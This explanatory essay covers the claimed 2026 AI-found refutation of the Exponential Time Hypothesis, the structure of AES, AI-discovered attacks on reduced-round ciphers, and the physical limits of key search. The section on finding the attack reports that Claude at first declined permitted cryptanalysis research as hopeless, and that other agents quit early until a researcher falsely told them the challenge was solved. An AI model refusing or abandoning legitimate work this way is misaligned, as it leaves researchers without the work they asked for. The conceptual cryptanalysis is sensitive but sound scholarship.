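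Checking one assignment is quick, but n variables have 2^n assignments. Before 2026 the best 3-SAT algorithms took about 1.307^n steps, or 2^(0.386n), which is far fewer than 2^n but still exponential. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that for some fixed δ above zero, every 3-SAT algorithm needs at least 2^(δn) steps on some formulas. If ETH is true, researchers might keep lowering the 0.386, but never below δ.

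ETH is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP. An algorithm that solved 3-SAT in 2^√n steps would refute ETH but would not prove that P = NP, because 2^√n outgrows every polynomial.

The hypothesis mattered because computer scientists used it to show that other problems were hard. If someone can convert every 3-SAT formula with n variables into a graph problem of size proportional to n, a subexponential algorithm for the graph problem would also solve 3-SAT in subexponential time. ETH therefore ruled out such algorithms. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, put the number of such results at "hundreds if not thousands".

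One of them concerned Cluster Editing, which asks whether adding or removing at most k links can turn a network into separate groups whose members are all linked to each other. For more than a decade the fastest algorithm took about 1.62^k steps, and ETH implied that no algorithm could run in time subexponential in k. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) reopened the question after OpenAI's announcement and showed how to turn any 3-SAT algorithm into a Cluster Editing algorithm whose speed depends on that of the 3-SAT algorithm.

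### What the two companies announced

OpenAI attributes its proof to an internal model. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, the company says that the model found the proof on 16 October and that it checked the proof in Lean the next day. The algorithm is deterministic, and it counts the satisfying assignments instead of only deciding whether any exist. Apart from polynomial factors, its stated running time on a formula with n variables is

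2^(C · n · log log n / √(log n)),

where C is a constant that depends only on the maximum length of a clause. If the number of clauses is at most a fixed multiple of n, the factor log log n disappears.

This contradicts ETH because the factor multiplying n in the exponent tends to zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed δ. The factor shrinks very slowly. With natural logarithms and C = 1, it is about 0.71 for a million variables and still about 0.36 for 10^100.

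*Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the version OpenAI formalised in Lean has (log log n)² in place of log log n. This weaker bound is still enough to refute ETH, because the exponent grows more slowly than n. Stefan Szeider of TU Wien compared the formal statement with the intended result, which Lean cannot do, and judged the statement correct for the weaker bound.

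Anthropic's recursive algorithm for 3-SAT has the same general bound as OpenAI's, with a single log log n. According to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), each level of recursion squares the number of nodes in the calculation but reduces the exponent by only a constant factor.

Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT are organising an independent review of both companies' claims. OpenAI had approached outside experts before the announcement. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" that specialists still have to turn into scientific understanding. Enter.co reports that the three organisers wrote that nobody should take their participation as certification. They asked for all the raw data, and OpenAI agreed to publish it and to pay for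 a conference. The day before, a panel of mathematical advisers had recommended that companies not choose reviewers in advance, because this gives some researchers earlier access than others.

The review was still under way in November and had produced no public verdict. Many researchers, including Brunner and colleagues, were already writing as though ETH were false. The Lean proof is a good reason to expect the main claim to survive, since a computer has checked every step and an outside expert has checked the statement.

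### Counting solutions by splitting the formula

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains the method in the main part of OpenAI's preprint with a two-clause formula, (x₁ or x₂) and (x₂ or x₃). For each assignment of true or false to the three variables, a clause scores 1 if the assignment satisfies it and 0 if not. The product of the two scores is 1 only if the assignment satisfies both clauses, so adding the products over all eight assignments gives the number of solutions, which is 5.

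Counting would be much easier if the clauses shared no variables. Two separate groups of 50 variables take 2 × 2^50 trials, because one can count the solutions of each group and multiply, whereas 100 connected variables may take 2^100. In the example, x₂ connects the two clauses. The algorithm weakens this connection by introducing a number T and replacing x₂, in the second clause only, with the mixture

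(1 − T)x₂ + Tx₃.

The score of a clause "a or b" is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), which also works when a is not exactly 0 or 1. If x₃ = 1, the second clause scores 1 whatever T is, and the three of the four assignments that satisfy the first clause contribute 3 to the total. If x₃ = 0, the second clause scores (1 − T)x₂, and the two assignments with x₂ = 1 contribute 2(1 − T). The total is therefore 5 − 2T.

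When T = 1, the second clause becomes "x₃ or x₃" and no longer involves x₂. This splits the formula into two parts, with 3 solutions and 1 solution, so the total is 3 × 1 = 3. The algorithm is meant to compute the total at T = 0, where the formula does not split. Because the total is linear in T, its value of 3 and slope of −2 at T = 1 give a total of 5 at T = 0.

For a large formula, the total is a polynomial of high degree in T. The algorithm computes the polynomial's value, its slope, the rate at which the slope changes, and so on, at several values of T where the formula nearly splits into separate groups of variables. It uses these results to reconstruct the value at T = 0. Some connections between the groups remain even at those values of T, so the algorithm describes each group to the others with a few summaries, such as how many of its variables are true, and goes through every combination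 of the summaries' values. The slopes also take a lot of computation, because a slight change in T reconnects the groups.

OpenAI's construction balances these costs by using r groups of at most 2n/r variables each, where r grows like √(log n)/(log log n)². Counting the solutions in one group by trying every assignment takes up to 2^(2n/r) steps, which is why the weaker bound has the form it does. An appendix of the preprint reaches the sharper bound differently, by combining small tables of numbers along a network.

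### Exhaustive search below 2^131071

The stated bounds don't specify C, which strongly affects how large a problem must be before the algorithm becomes useful. Dias and Lima calculate that the general bound drops below the 2^n of exhaustive search at about 10^32 variables if C is 2, 10^126 if C is 3 and 10^3517 if C is 10. Even if C is 1, the general bound would not drop below the older 1.307^n until about 10^79 variables, close to the number of atoms in the observable universe.

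In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider avoided the unknown constant by working from the parameters and tests in OpenAI's preprint. The algorithm first tests whether its input is large enough for the new method, and if not, it tries every assignment. Szeider found that the algorithm in the appendix tries every assignment on all inputs with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

This figure follows from the parameters that Dias and Lima list. The algorithm takes the base-2 logarithm of the number of variables and clauses, rounds it up, divides it by 2^17 = 131,072 and discards the remainder. The result is the number of levels of detail that the method keeps, which must be at least 1. The logarithm must therefore exceed 131,071, so the number of variables and clauses must exceed 2^131071. That number has 39,457 digits, whereas the number of atoms in the observable universe has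 about 81.

The new method does not immediately become faster above that threshold. Dias and Lima traced the constants through the proof for formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable, and found that the proved running time stays above 2^n until the number of variables and clauses exceeds 2 to the power of about a billion.

| Method | What happens at the threshold | Size of formula |
|---|---|---|
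| OpenAI, main text | stops being exhaustive search | 2^(10^10) variables |
| OpenAI, appendix | stops being exhaustive search | 2^131071 variables and clauses |
| OpenAI, appendix | proved time can fall below 2^n | about 2^(10^9) variables and clauses |
| Any grid algorithm of Anthropic's type | can first gain on general 3-SAT | about 2^6000 variables |

The thresholds apply to particular algorithms and proofs, so they don't limit how fast 3-SAT can be solved. Researchers have already begun to lower them. The figure in the last row comes from *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, which allows any choice of constants and components within one family of methods but uses a simplified model of how much computation they need. A useful algorithm would need a method outside that family.

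### Writing a key search as a formula

To attack a generator through 3-SAT, an attacker first describes it as a circuit of simple logic gates. Suppose that a gate sets z to true exactly when x and y are both true. Three clauses express this:

(not x or not y or z) and (x or not z) and (y or not z).

An XOR gate can be written as four clauses. The attacker assigns one variable to each bit of the seed and one to each gate's result. They then write the clauses for every gate and fix the output bits to the values that the generator produced. Any satisfying assignment contains a seed that produces this output. The same method inverts any one-way function for which the attacker has a circuit.

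An algorithm that works on every formula also works on these, so the protection comes from the length of the formula rather than from the difference between worst-case and average-case hardness. The running time depends on n, the number of variables, and most of those variables describe gates.

When the target is AES, the attacker knows one block of input and its output, and wants the 128-bit key. The cipher repeatedly applies a substitution to groups of eight bits, and even a compact circuit for one substitution needs more than 110 gates. Encrypting one block takes 200 substitutions, including those that expand the key, so the substitutions alone give the formula over 22,000 variables.

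The key determines all the other variables, so trying every key takes 2^128 runs of the cipher, not 2^22,000. OpenAI's bound for formulas with few clauses per variable, with C = 1, would be about 2^7,000 steps. To match the search over keys, the exponent would have to be the number of variables divided by about 170, but the bound divides it only by √(log n), which is about 3 at this size. Encodings with fewer variables exist, but they still use thousands.

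The length of the formula also limits what the result means for one-way functions in theory. If f takes k bits of input and its circuit has k² gates, the bound is roughly 2^(k²/√(log k)), which is far worse than trying all 2^k inputs. Even k log k gates are too many, because log k grows faster than √(log k). *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes this obstacle for problems that require a connected solution in a network of n points. A natural formula for connectedness needs about n log n variables, so the claimed bounds no longer give a subexponential algorithm.

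The refutation affects functions whose circuits grow only in proportion to k. In 2000, Goldreich proposed candidate one-way functions of this kind, in which each output bit depends on only a few input bits. For any δ > 0, an attacker could invert any function with such circuits in fewer than 2^(δk) steps once k is large enough. But a one-way function only has to resist attackers limited to polynomial time, and the new running time is far above every polynomial, so one-way functions, and with them pseudorandom generators, may still exist.

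Researchers have also used OpenAI's result to attack structured lattices. In a footnote to its assessment, CIRG describes these attacks as classical and "slightly subexponential-time", and distinguishes them from Anthropic's quantum algorithm. The footnote does not say who developed them or give exact running times. Structure may help because it shortens the formula. Checking a guess against an unstructured table takes on the order of n² gates, while efficient polynomial multiplication needs only slightly more than n.

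Unlike Anthropic's algorithm, these attacks don't need a quantum computer, but they should have no practical effect at present. On any formula that fits in a computer, OpenAI's algorithm, which the attacks run, performs an exhaustive search. The group knew of these attacks when it advised users to keep moving to the lattice standards.

### What a practical algorithm would do

An algorithm that solved 3-SAT in about n² steps, with a small constant, would break every pseudorandom generator in use. Each run on the 22,000-variable formula for AES would take about half a billion steps. An attacker could find the key even if the algorithm only reported whether a solution exists. The attacker could set the first key bit to 1, run the algorithm, change the bit to 0 if the formula no longer had a solution, and then move to the next bit. Finding the whole key would take 128 runs, or about a minute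 on a machine that performs a billion steps a second.

The same program would recover a generator's seed from output slightly longer than the seed. The attacker would not need to find a trapdoor, a symmetry or any other weakness in the design. A longer seed would help little, because the formula would grow roughly in proportion to the seed, and the running time would grow only with the square of the formula's size.

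Public-key schemes would fail too. To factor an RSA modulus, for example, an attacker would write multiplication as a circuit, set its output to the modulus, and solve for the inputs. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) concludes that people would need a completely different way to communicate securely. Fresh coin flips and the one-time pad would remain safe.

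The unlimited predictor plays matching pennies by counting the seeds that fit the earlier moves. Each of those seeds corresponds to exactly one satisfying assignment of the formula, so a practical version of OpenAI's algorithm, which counts satisfying assignments, could play as well as the predictor. An ordinary computer could then win almost every round of a long game against a player with a short seed.

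A polynomial running time would not be enough by itself to break AES, since an algorithm that took n^10 steps would take longer on the AES formula than trying all the keys. OpenAI's algorithm is not polynomial, and on this formula it would just try every assignment. Impagliazzo told the news agency AFP that a confirmed result would have "no immediate consequences for almost all people", according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*.

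### A widely held belief about hardness

The result, if the review confirms it, will still weaken one of the main reasons for trusting hardness assumptions. Most researchers accepted ETH because capable people had worked on 3-SAT for decades and found only exponential algorithms. Cryptographers trust their generators for a similar reason. Two AI companies announced subexponential algorithms for 3-SAT on the same day. If the result holds, the many failed attempts were poor evidence that no such algorithm existed.

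Williams had publicly doubted ETH for years and told AFP that he felt vindicated. Paturi was surprised. Impagliazzo said he would have much preferred a human discoverer who could explain the thinking behind the proof.

How far confidence in other assumptions should fall depends on how badly ETH failed. ETH made a precise claim about growth, and the new algorithms violate it by a factor in the exponent that grows more slowly than √(log n). Brunner and colleagues point out that the algorithms do not refute an older, weaker claim, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. Brunner and colleagues also prove that this hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above zero. Many results that relied on ETH still hold in a weaker form under the Satisfiability Hypothesis.

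Problems did not become easy just because the argument for their hardness failed. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) discusses the task of choosing one point from each row of a k-by-k grid so that all the chosen points are linked to each other. The direct ways of writing this problem as a formula use either too many variables or clauses that grow too long, so the new algorithms give no general improvement on trying all k^k choices.

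These hypotheses concern the worst case, so neither would prove that one-way functions exist. The Satisfiability Hypothesis still helps show how much further an attack through 3-SAT would have to go. An algorithm that took 2^√n steps would refute it, and would need about 2^148 steps for the 22,000-variable AES formula. A shorter encoding might reduce that to fewer than 2^128 steps.

Dias and Lima show that one form of OpenAI's interpolation method cannot do much better than that. On typical random formulas with more than three clauses per variable, it needs at least 2^(c√n) steps for some constant c > 0, if steps are counted as in the preprint's procedure. But their proof does not cover the preprint's sharper methods, and nobody has proved that 3-SAT requires even 2^√n steps.

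## AES as a pseudorandom generator

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which NIST adopted in 2001 after a public competition, encrypts most web traffic. It is also the core of many random number generators, including the one in Intel processors. Writing AES as a 3-SAT formula has so far given attackers no practical advantage. Cryptographers have also attacked the cipher directly for more than 25 years.

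### Counter mode

AES takes a secret key of 128, 192 or 256 bits and a 128-bit block, and returns another 128-bit block. Each key shuffles the 2^128 possible blocks, so two different inputs never give the same output with the same key.

To use AES as a generator, a program draws a random key k as its seed and encrypts the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on:

AES_k(0), AES_k(1), AES_k(2), ...

This is counter mode, in which the inputs are public and only the key is secret. A player who needs 10,000 moves for matching pennies has to encrypt 79 numbers, which takes an ordinary processor about a microsecond.

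A theorem connects the security of this generator to that of the cipher. Suppose that no feasible test can tell AES under a random key from a random shuffle of all the blocks with an advantage above ε. Then no feasible test can tell q blocks of counter-mode output from coin flips with an advantage above

ε + q(q − 1)/2^129.

The second term exists because a random shuffle never repeats a block, while truly random blocks occasionally repeat. Among q random blocks there are q(q − 1)/2 pairs, each matching with probability 2^−128. Otherwise, the shuffle's outputs look exactly like random blocks.

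The second term is 2^−65 for 2^32 blocks, or about 69 gigabytes, and reaches 1/2 at 2^64 blocks, or nearly 300 million terabytes. With that much output, someone could fairly often tell it from coin flips by noticing that no block had repeated, though this would hardly help to predict the next block. Users can avoid the problem by changing the key long before then.

The theorem does not establish how small ε is. Cryptographers believe it is tiny because everyone who has tried to break the cipher has failed.

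### What happens in a round

AES arranges the 16 bytes of a block in a four-by-four grid and XORs them with key material. It then repeats a round of four steps:

1. It replaces each byte with another according to a fixed table, the S-box.
2. It rotates the second, third and fourth rows of the grid by one, two and three places.
3. It replaces the four bytes of each column with four fixed combinations of them.
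4. It XORs the grid with a round key, which it computes from the main key.

A 128-bit key gets 10 rounds and a 256-bit key gets 14. The last round leaves out the third step.

The cipher needs all four steps. If the S-box were linear, the whole cipher would be too, and an attacker could find the key by solving linear equations, as they can with the Mersenne Twister. Without the rotation, the columns would never affect each other, so AES would split into four small ciphers with 2^32 possible inputs each. Without the round keys, anyone could run the cipher backwards.

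More rounds spread each change further and make its effect harder to predict. If two inputs differ in one byte, their grids differ in four bytes after one round and usually in all 16 after two. For a given input difference, the S-box produces any particular output difference with probability at most 4/256, or 2^−6. Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, who designed AES, proved that every path a difference can take through four rounds involves at least 25 S-boxes. An attacker who predicts a single path is therefore right with probability at most about 2^−150, too low to be useful when there are only 2^128 blocks.

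This proof covers only one way of attacking the cipher. For all the others, cryptographers estimate the margin by attacking versions with fewer rounds.

### The best attacks before 2026

In 2011, Andrey Bogdanov, Dmitry Khovratovich and Christian Rechberger published the first single-key attack on full AES. It goes through every key, but groups the keys so that many share parts of the computation. Later refinements have reduced the work by only a fraction of a bit.

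| Version | Rounds attacked | Chosen inputs | Work, in encryptions | Exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 7 of 10 | 2^105 | 2^99 | 2^128 |
| AES-128 | 10 of 10 | 2^88 | 2^126.2 | 2^128 |
| AES-256 | 9 of 14 | 2^120 | 2^203 | 2^256 |
| AES-256 | 14 of 14 | 2^40 | 2^254.4 | 2^256 |

Other than this slightly faster search, no published attack on AES-128 breaks more than 7 of its 10 rounds. Cryptographers first broke 7 rounds in 2000, so the margin of three rounds has not changed in 26 years. The record for AES-256 is 10 of 14 rounds, which leaves a margin of four.

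AES-256 has a weakness when an attacker can see encryptions under several keys related in a way the attacker chose. In 2009, Alex Biryukov and Dmitry Khovratovich described such an attack on all 14 rounds that takes about 2^99.5 steps. The attack does not affect a generator whose user draws each key independently at random.

### The attack that Claude found

*Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box* (Nasr and Carlini, July 2026) reports a faster attack on 7 rounds of AES-128 that Claude Mythos Preview found. The attack improves on the 7-round attack in the first row of the table, which comes from *Improved Key Recovery Attacks on Reduced-Round AES in the Single-Key Setting* (Derbez, Fouque and Jean, 2013).

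Both attacks rely on four rounds of AES behaving slightly differently from a random function. The attacker uses 256 inputs that, after the first round, differ only in one byte, which takes every possible value. The attacker wants one byte of each result four rounds later. A random function could produce any of 2^2048 lists of 256 bytes, but four rounds of AES can produce only a tiny fraction of them. Further restrictions on the inputs reduce the number of possible lists to about 2^88, and the attacker stores a fingerprint of each in a table.

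The attacker then guesses the key bytes that affect the outer rounds, uses them to work inwards from the real inputs and outputs, and looks up the resulting list in the table. A wrong guess almost never matches an entry. Nine key bytes matter, but the choice of inputs leaves only about 2^16 combinations of the first eight. The 2013 attack tried all 256 values of the ninth.

The new fingerprint makes that last guess unnecessary. The S-box takes the reciprocal of a byte in a number system with 256 elements, then applies a linear map and adds a constant. Addition in this system is XOR, so any number plus itself is 0. Suppose that the byte just before the S-box is s in one encryption and s + d in another. The attacker can compute both S-box outputs except for the unknown key byte, which is XORed into each. Adding the two outputs cancels the key byte and the constant, and undoing the linear map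 leaves

1/s + 1/(s + d) = d / (s(s + d)).

The reciprocal of this is

g = s²/d + s.

The attacker knows g from the outputs, and the table covers the possible values of d. Each g equals s²/d + s, where s is unknown but the same for the whole list. A quantity such as (g₁ + g₂)/(g₃ + g₄) does not depend on s, because the additions cancel the added s and the division cancels the factor s². The fingerprint combines all the values in a similar way that also ignores their order, because the attacker cannot tell which table value corresponds to which encryption.

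Computing this fingerprint directly takes about 2^19 table lookups, compared with 1,280 for each guess in the 2013 attack, so it would have added more work than it saved. The model found shortcuts that reduced this to between 390 and 1,690 lookups, depending on how one counts. The total work fell from 2^99 encryptions to between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4, which makes the attack 200 to 800 times faster. Nasr and Carlini timed the main steps of both attacks on one machine and measured a speedup of about 360 times, or about 115 times if the older attack also used the new shortcuts.

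The same idea will not remove another guess, because the other key bytes reach the S-box only through the column-mixing step, which destroys the simple relation between g and d.

The attack still needs 2^105 chosen inputs. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) calculates that just sending that many blocks at a terabyte a second would take about 20 trillion years. A version that balances data, time and memory reduces the largest of the three from 2^99 to 2^96.3. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption*, this improvement of 2.7 bits, or a factor of about 6.5, is the fairer measure.

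Even a 7-round counter-mode generator would be safer than these figures suggest. The attack needs sets of 2^64 inputs in which eight bytes, spread over all four columns, take every possible value. A generator that counts up from 0 does not complete one such set until it has produced nearly 2^112 blocks, long after its output stops looking random at around 2^64 blocks.

### Finding and checking the attack

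Claude at first declined to look for an attack on AES, saying "there's nothing easy to find" in such a heavily studied cipher. Anthropic published the prompts that got it to try. One told Claude that models "tend to think it is impossible" and need prompting, and in response it rewrote the software that directed its own agents. A later prompt asked for an attack on 7 rounds of the cipher. Over the next three days Claude received three more substantive prompts, all telling it to keep looking for something new and difficult. It then found the central idea and refined it over a few more days. It produced about a billion tokens in total, the word fragments in which a language model writes.

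Two researchers who are not specialists in cryptography then spent nearly a month checking the result. Nobody can run an attack of this size, so they ran it from start to finish on a miniature version of AES with a 24-bit key and recovered all eight keys they tried. On the real cipher with 7 rounds, they recovered all 50 keys they tried, but skipped the two infeasible parts by building only the correct table entry and using the key to find a suitable input. A computer-checked proof shows that the full fingerprint rarely matches by accident on random data, but the attack stores a shortened fingerprint, for which the evidence is experimental.

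Human cryptographers were close to the same idea. One day after Anthropic's announcement, Bao, Guo and colleagues (2026) submitted *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES* to an online archive. They also use the reciprocal in the S-box to reduce the time and memory of the 2013 attack. They were surprised that nobody had examined this use of such a well-known property.

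The cryptographer JP Aumasson points out in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026) that the model found no stronger attack, let alone one on all ten rounds. He thinks this failure may matter more than what the model did find. But the search took only about a week and cost around $100,000, so it is weak evidence of what a better model could find in a year.

### Other symmetric ciphers

Claude made more progress on less studied ciphers. LEA is an international standard for devices with little computing power, and its 128-bit version has 24 rounds. The best earlier attack on 13 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of inputs and 2^86 steps. According to Anthropic, Claude's attack needs fewer than 2^30 inputs and finds the key on a desktop computer. Anthropic's announcement gives the time as within an hour in one place and a few hours in another. LEA's designers had considered 17 rounds enough for security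 and added seven more.

The model also found a practical attack on 6 of the 32 rounds of Serpent, which competed with AES to become the standard. Earlier attacks on 6 rounds required more than 2^70 pairs of inputs and 2^90 decryptions. It improved attacks on the cipher Salsa20 and the hash functions Poseidon and SHA-1 by less than a factor of 10. Anthropic announced all these results before writing them up in full, but anyone can confirm a practical attack by running it on a random key.

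SpoC, a symmetric encryption scheme that also detects tampering, entered a NIST competition for encryption on small devices but did not become a standard. Two Claude models independently found a way to recover its 128-bit key with just two queries, according to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption*. The result comes from CryptanalysisBench, a set of test problems that Anthropic built with three universities. *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026), a post on Bruce Schneier's blog, quotes the benchmark's creators as saying that the attack exploits a design flaw and was, as far as they know, new. SpoC was broken even though its key, unlike the keys of public-key schemes, has no secret structure.

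In November, AI agents also improved attacks on AES used as a hash function, which condenses a long message into a short fingerprint. The attacker tries to find two messages with the same fingerprint. This is easier than finding a key because nothing is secret and the attacker can choose the values that AES uses as keys. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that found such a pair for 7 rounds of AES-128 when the attacker could also choose the starting value. The successful run took about nine seconds on a laptop, whereas the best earlier method would have needed about 2^56 steps.

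The agents also solved a challenge, open for 15 years, to find two messages with the same hash under a shortened version of Keccak, the function behind the SHA-3 standard. Like Claude, they had stopped too early, and a researcher got them to continue by falsely telling them that someone had already solved it. Liu and colleagues put the cost of running the language models for all 13 results at under $1,000, excluding the computers that carried out the attacks. Anyone can check the message pairs with standard software. None of this weakens the full ten-round AES or the full 24-round SHA-3.

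*Black Box Cryptanalysis of AES128* (2026) claims that full AES-128 is probably breakable. It reports recovering keys with 64, 72 or 80 unknown bits and extrapolates to all 128. The method repeatedly applies a function built from the cipher and looks for a cycle in the results. Going from 80 to 128 unknown bits would make an ordinary search 2^48 times longer, and the paper gives no evidence at full size that its method avoids this growth. If the claim were right, recovering one random 128-bit key could prove it.

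### The energy needed to try every key

If nobody ever finds a much better attack, an opponent has to search through the keys. Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information at temperature T releases heat of at least

kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. At 3 kelvin, slightly above the temperature of empty space, this is about 2.9 × 10^−23 joules. Suppose that each trial key costs the attacker one erased bit. Then the whole search needs at least

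2^128 × 2.9 × 10^−23 ≈ 10^16 joules

for a 128-bit key. That is 2.7 terawatt-hours, or less than an hour of the world's electricity production. This limit therefore gives a 128-bit key hardly any protection.

Searching all 256-bit keys would take 2^128 times as much energy as searching all 128-bit keys, or about 3 × 10^54 joules. The Sun will give off about 1.2 × 10^44 joules over its ten-billion-year lifetime, so the search would take the lifetime output of about 27 billion suns.

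| | 128-bit key | 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| Number of keys | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.2 × 10^77 |
| Minimum energy at 3 kelvin, one erased bit per key | 10^16 joules | 3 × 10^54 joules |
| Equivalent | 47 minutes of world electricity | 27 billion suns over their lifetimes |

An attacker who finds the key halfway through needs half as much energy. Real machines need vastly more, because they erase many bits per trial and use far more than the minimum energy on each. The best Bitcoin-mining chips use roughly 10^−11 joules per attempt. At that rate, trying all 128-bit keys would take 3.4 × 10^27 joules, or more than five million years of humanity's present energy use. A superintelligence might reduce this figure a great deal by designing better chips.

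The limit also assumes that the machine erases information. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can in principle do any calculation reversibly, keeping enough information to clear its working memory by running the steps backwards. Landauer's argument sets no minimum energy for such a machine, so the figure of 27 billion suns is not a universal physical limit. Nobody has built a reversible computer of useful size, and it would have to work slowly to waste little energy. It would also still have to try the keys, and a billion billion machines each trying a billion billion keys a second would need more than 10^33 years to try every 256-bit key.

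An attacker who will accept any user's key needs fewer trials than one looking for a particular user's key. Everyone who starts counting from 0 encrypts the same first block. If an attacker has the encrypted block from 2^40 different users of AES-128, it can compare each trial key's output with all of them at once, and should find one user's key after about 2^88 trials. A machine trying 10^18 keys a second would take about ten years. With 256-bit keys, the same attack needs 2^216 trials. Starting each counter at a different random number also prevents the attack.

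### Grover's search

A quantum computer can search with far fewer trials, using a method Lov Grover published in 1996. The machine starts with equal amplitudes for all the keys and then repeats two operations. The first tests all the keys together and reverses the sign of the right key's amplitude. The second replaces every amplitude a with 2m − a, where m is the average amplitude.

With four keys, each amplitude starts at 1/2. Reversing the sign of the right key's amplitude gives −1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/2, which average 1/4. The second operation then changes the right key's amplitude to 2/4 + 1/2 = 1 and the others to 2/4 − 1/2 = 0. A measurement after this single round gives the right key with certainty.

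With N keys, the correct key's amplitude starts at 1/√N and at first grows by about 2/√N per round. It takes about (π/4)√N rounds to get close to 1. For AES-128 that is 1.4 × 10^19 rounds, compared with up to 3.4 × 10^38 trials on an ordinary computer, so the method in effect halves the key length.

No quantum algorithm, however clever, can do much better if it can only test keys. Bennett, Ethan Bernstein, Gilles Brassard and Umesh Vazirani proved this in 1997. Their proof compares two runs of the machine. In the first, the test rejects every key. The squared amplitudes always add up to 1, so a typical key has an amplitude of about 1/√N. In the second, the test accepts one such key. Each use of the test can move the machine's state away from the first run by at most about 2/√N, so after t uses the two runs differ by at most about 2t/√N. The machine can only give different answers if the runs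 end far apart, so t must be at least some constant times √N.

Dividing the work among many machines speeds up a quantum search much less than an ordinary one. If each machine searches a hundredth of the N keys, 100 ordinary computers finish 100 times sooner than one, but 100 quantum computers finish only 10 times sooner, because each still needs √(N/100) rounds. Christof Zalka showed in 1999 that no other way of dividing the search does better.

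Suppose a quantum computer could complete one round of Grover's algorithm every microsecond. This is generous, because each round includes a full run of AES, and in Gidney's estimates for RSA a single cycle of error checks takes a microsecond. One machine would need about 460,000 years to find an AES-128 key. To finish in a year, the attacker would need 460,000² machines, or about 210 billion. For AES-256, one machine would need more than 10^24 years.

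### What better reasoning could add

If an attacker can only test keys, greater intelligence does not reduce the number of trials needed. To do fundamentally better, a superintelligence would have to find structure in AES that lets it rule out many keys at once or compute part of the key directly.

The proof about Grover's search does not rule out a faster quantum attack on AES, because it treats the cipher as a sealed box that only accepts or rejects keys, while the design of AES is public. Quantum attacks have already exploited the structure of some other symmetric designs. In 2012 Hidenori Kuwakado and Masakatu Morii showed that a quantum computer could break the Even–Mansour cipher, which XORs a key into a block before and after a fixed public permutation. The key appears as a hidden period, much like the one Shor's algorithm finds. However, the attacker must be able to send superpositions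 of inputs to the device that holds the key, which is not possible when a generator's output is merely published.

AES has a lot of visible structure. In 2002 Nicolas Courtois and Josef Pieprzyk wrote AES-128 as 8,000 quadratic equations in 1,600 unknown bits, and suggested that a method called XSL might solve them faster than exhaustive search. In 2005 Carlos Cid and Gaëtan Leurent found that XSL does not work as its inventors had hoped. The equations are correct, but nobody knows a fast way to solve them. Claude's attack on 7 rounds exploits the same reciprocal in the S-box that makes these equations simple.

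No one has proved that such structure cannot lead to a fast attack on all ten rounds of AES-128 or all 14 of AES-256. A proof would have to show that every circuit that finds the key is enormous, and mathematicians are very far from being able to do that. The best lower bound so far for an explicitly defined function with a one-bit output is just over three gates per input bit. For 128 input bits, that is about 400 gates, fewer than AES uses for four of its 200 substitutions.

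## Whether the fall of some hard problems predicts the fall of all

Without proofs of security, predictions about what a superintelligence could break rest on indirect evidence. Ciphers like AES lack the algebraic structure that let attackers break SIKE and weaken HAWK, and they have survived decades of study. Both facts are evidence that a generator with a secret seed would withstand a superintelligence, but the strength of that evidence is disputed.

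### Why public-key schemes need structure

Schneier (2018), in *Cryptography after the Aliens Land*, imagined aliens whose mathematics was far ahead of ours. He thought they might break public-key cryptography, which is "all number theory", but could not imagine them breaking symmetric cryptography, which he called "nonlinear muddle". He argued that anyone can add more muddle, and suggested a version of AES with a 512-bit key and 128 rounds. The magazine essay dealt mostly with quantum computers, but AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) quoted the passage in an argument about AI.

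Ralph Merkle invented a scheme in the 1970s that shows how little secrecy strangers can achieve without special algebra. Alice publishes a million puzzles, each of which takes a million steps to solve and contains a random key and a serial number. Bob solves one at random and announces its serial number, so both know the key. An eavesdropper does not know which puzzle has that number and must solve half a million of them on average. Alice and Bob each do about a million steps, and the eavesdropper does about 500 billion.

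In Merkle's key-exchange scheme, the eavesdropper's work grows only as the square of the work done by the two parties. In 1989 Russell Impagliazzo and Steven Rudich proved that parties who share no secret and use a random function only as a black box can never gain more than a polynomial advantage over an eavesdropper. Twenty years later Boaz Barak and Mohammad Mahmoody showed that no such scheme can do better than Merkle's quadratic advantage. A practical public-key scheme therefore needs functions with some further property, such as the way exponents combine in RSA, and an attacker may be able to use that property too.

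AI Frontiers suggests that this may be a general rule, and that any structure clean enough to let strangers agree on a secret is also clean enough for an eavesdropper to exploit. The evidence is thin, since a few broken schemes do not show that every possible scheme fails. If the rule held, we would live in Minicrypt, where one-way functions exist but public-key encryption does not. A player with a secret seed would lose nothing, but other users would have to meet in person or rely on a trusted intermediary to set up keys. Schneier notes that Kerberos, a login system from the 1980s, and the GSM mobile phone standard already relied on symmetric cryptography alone.

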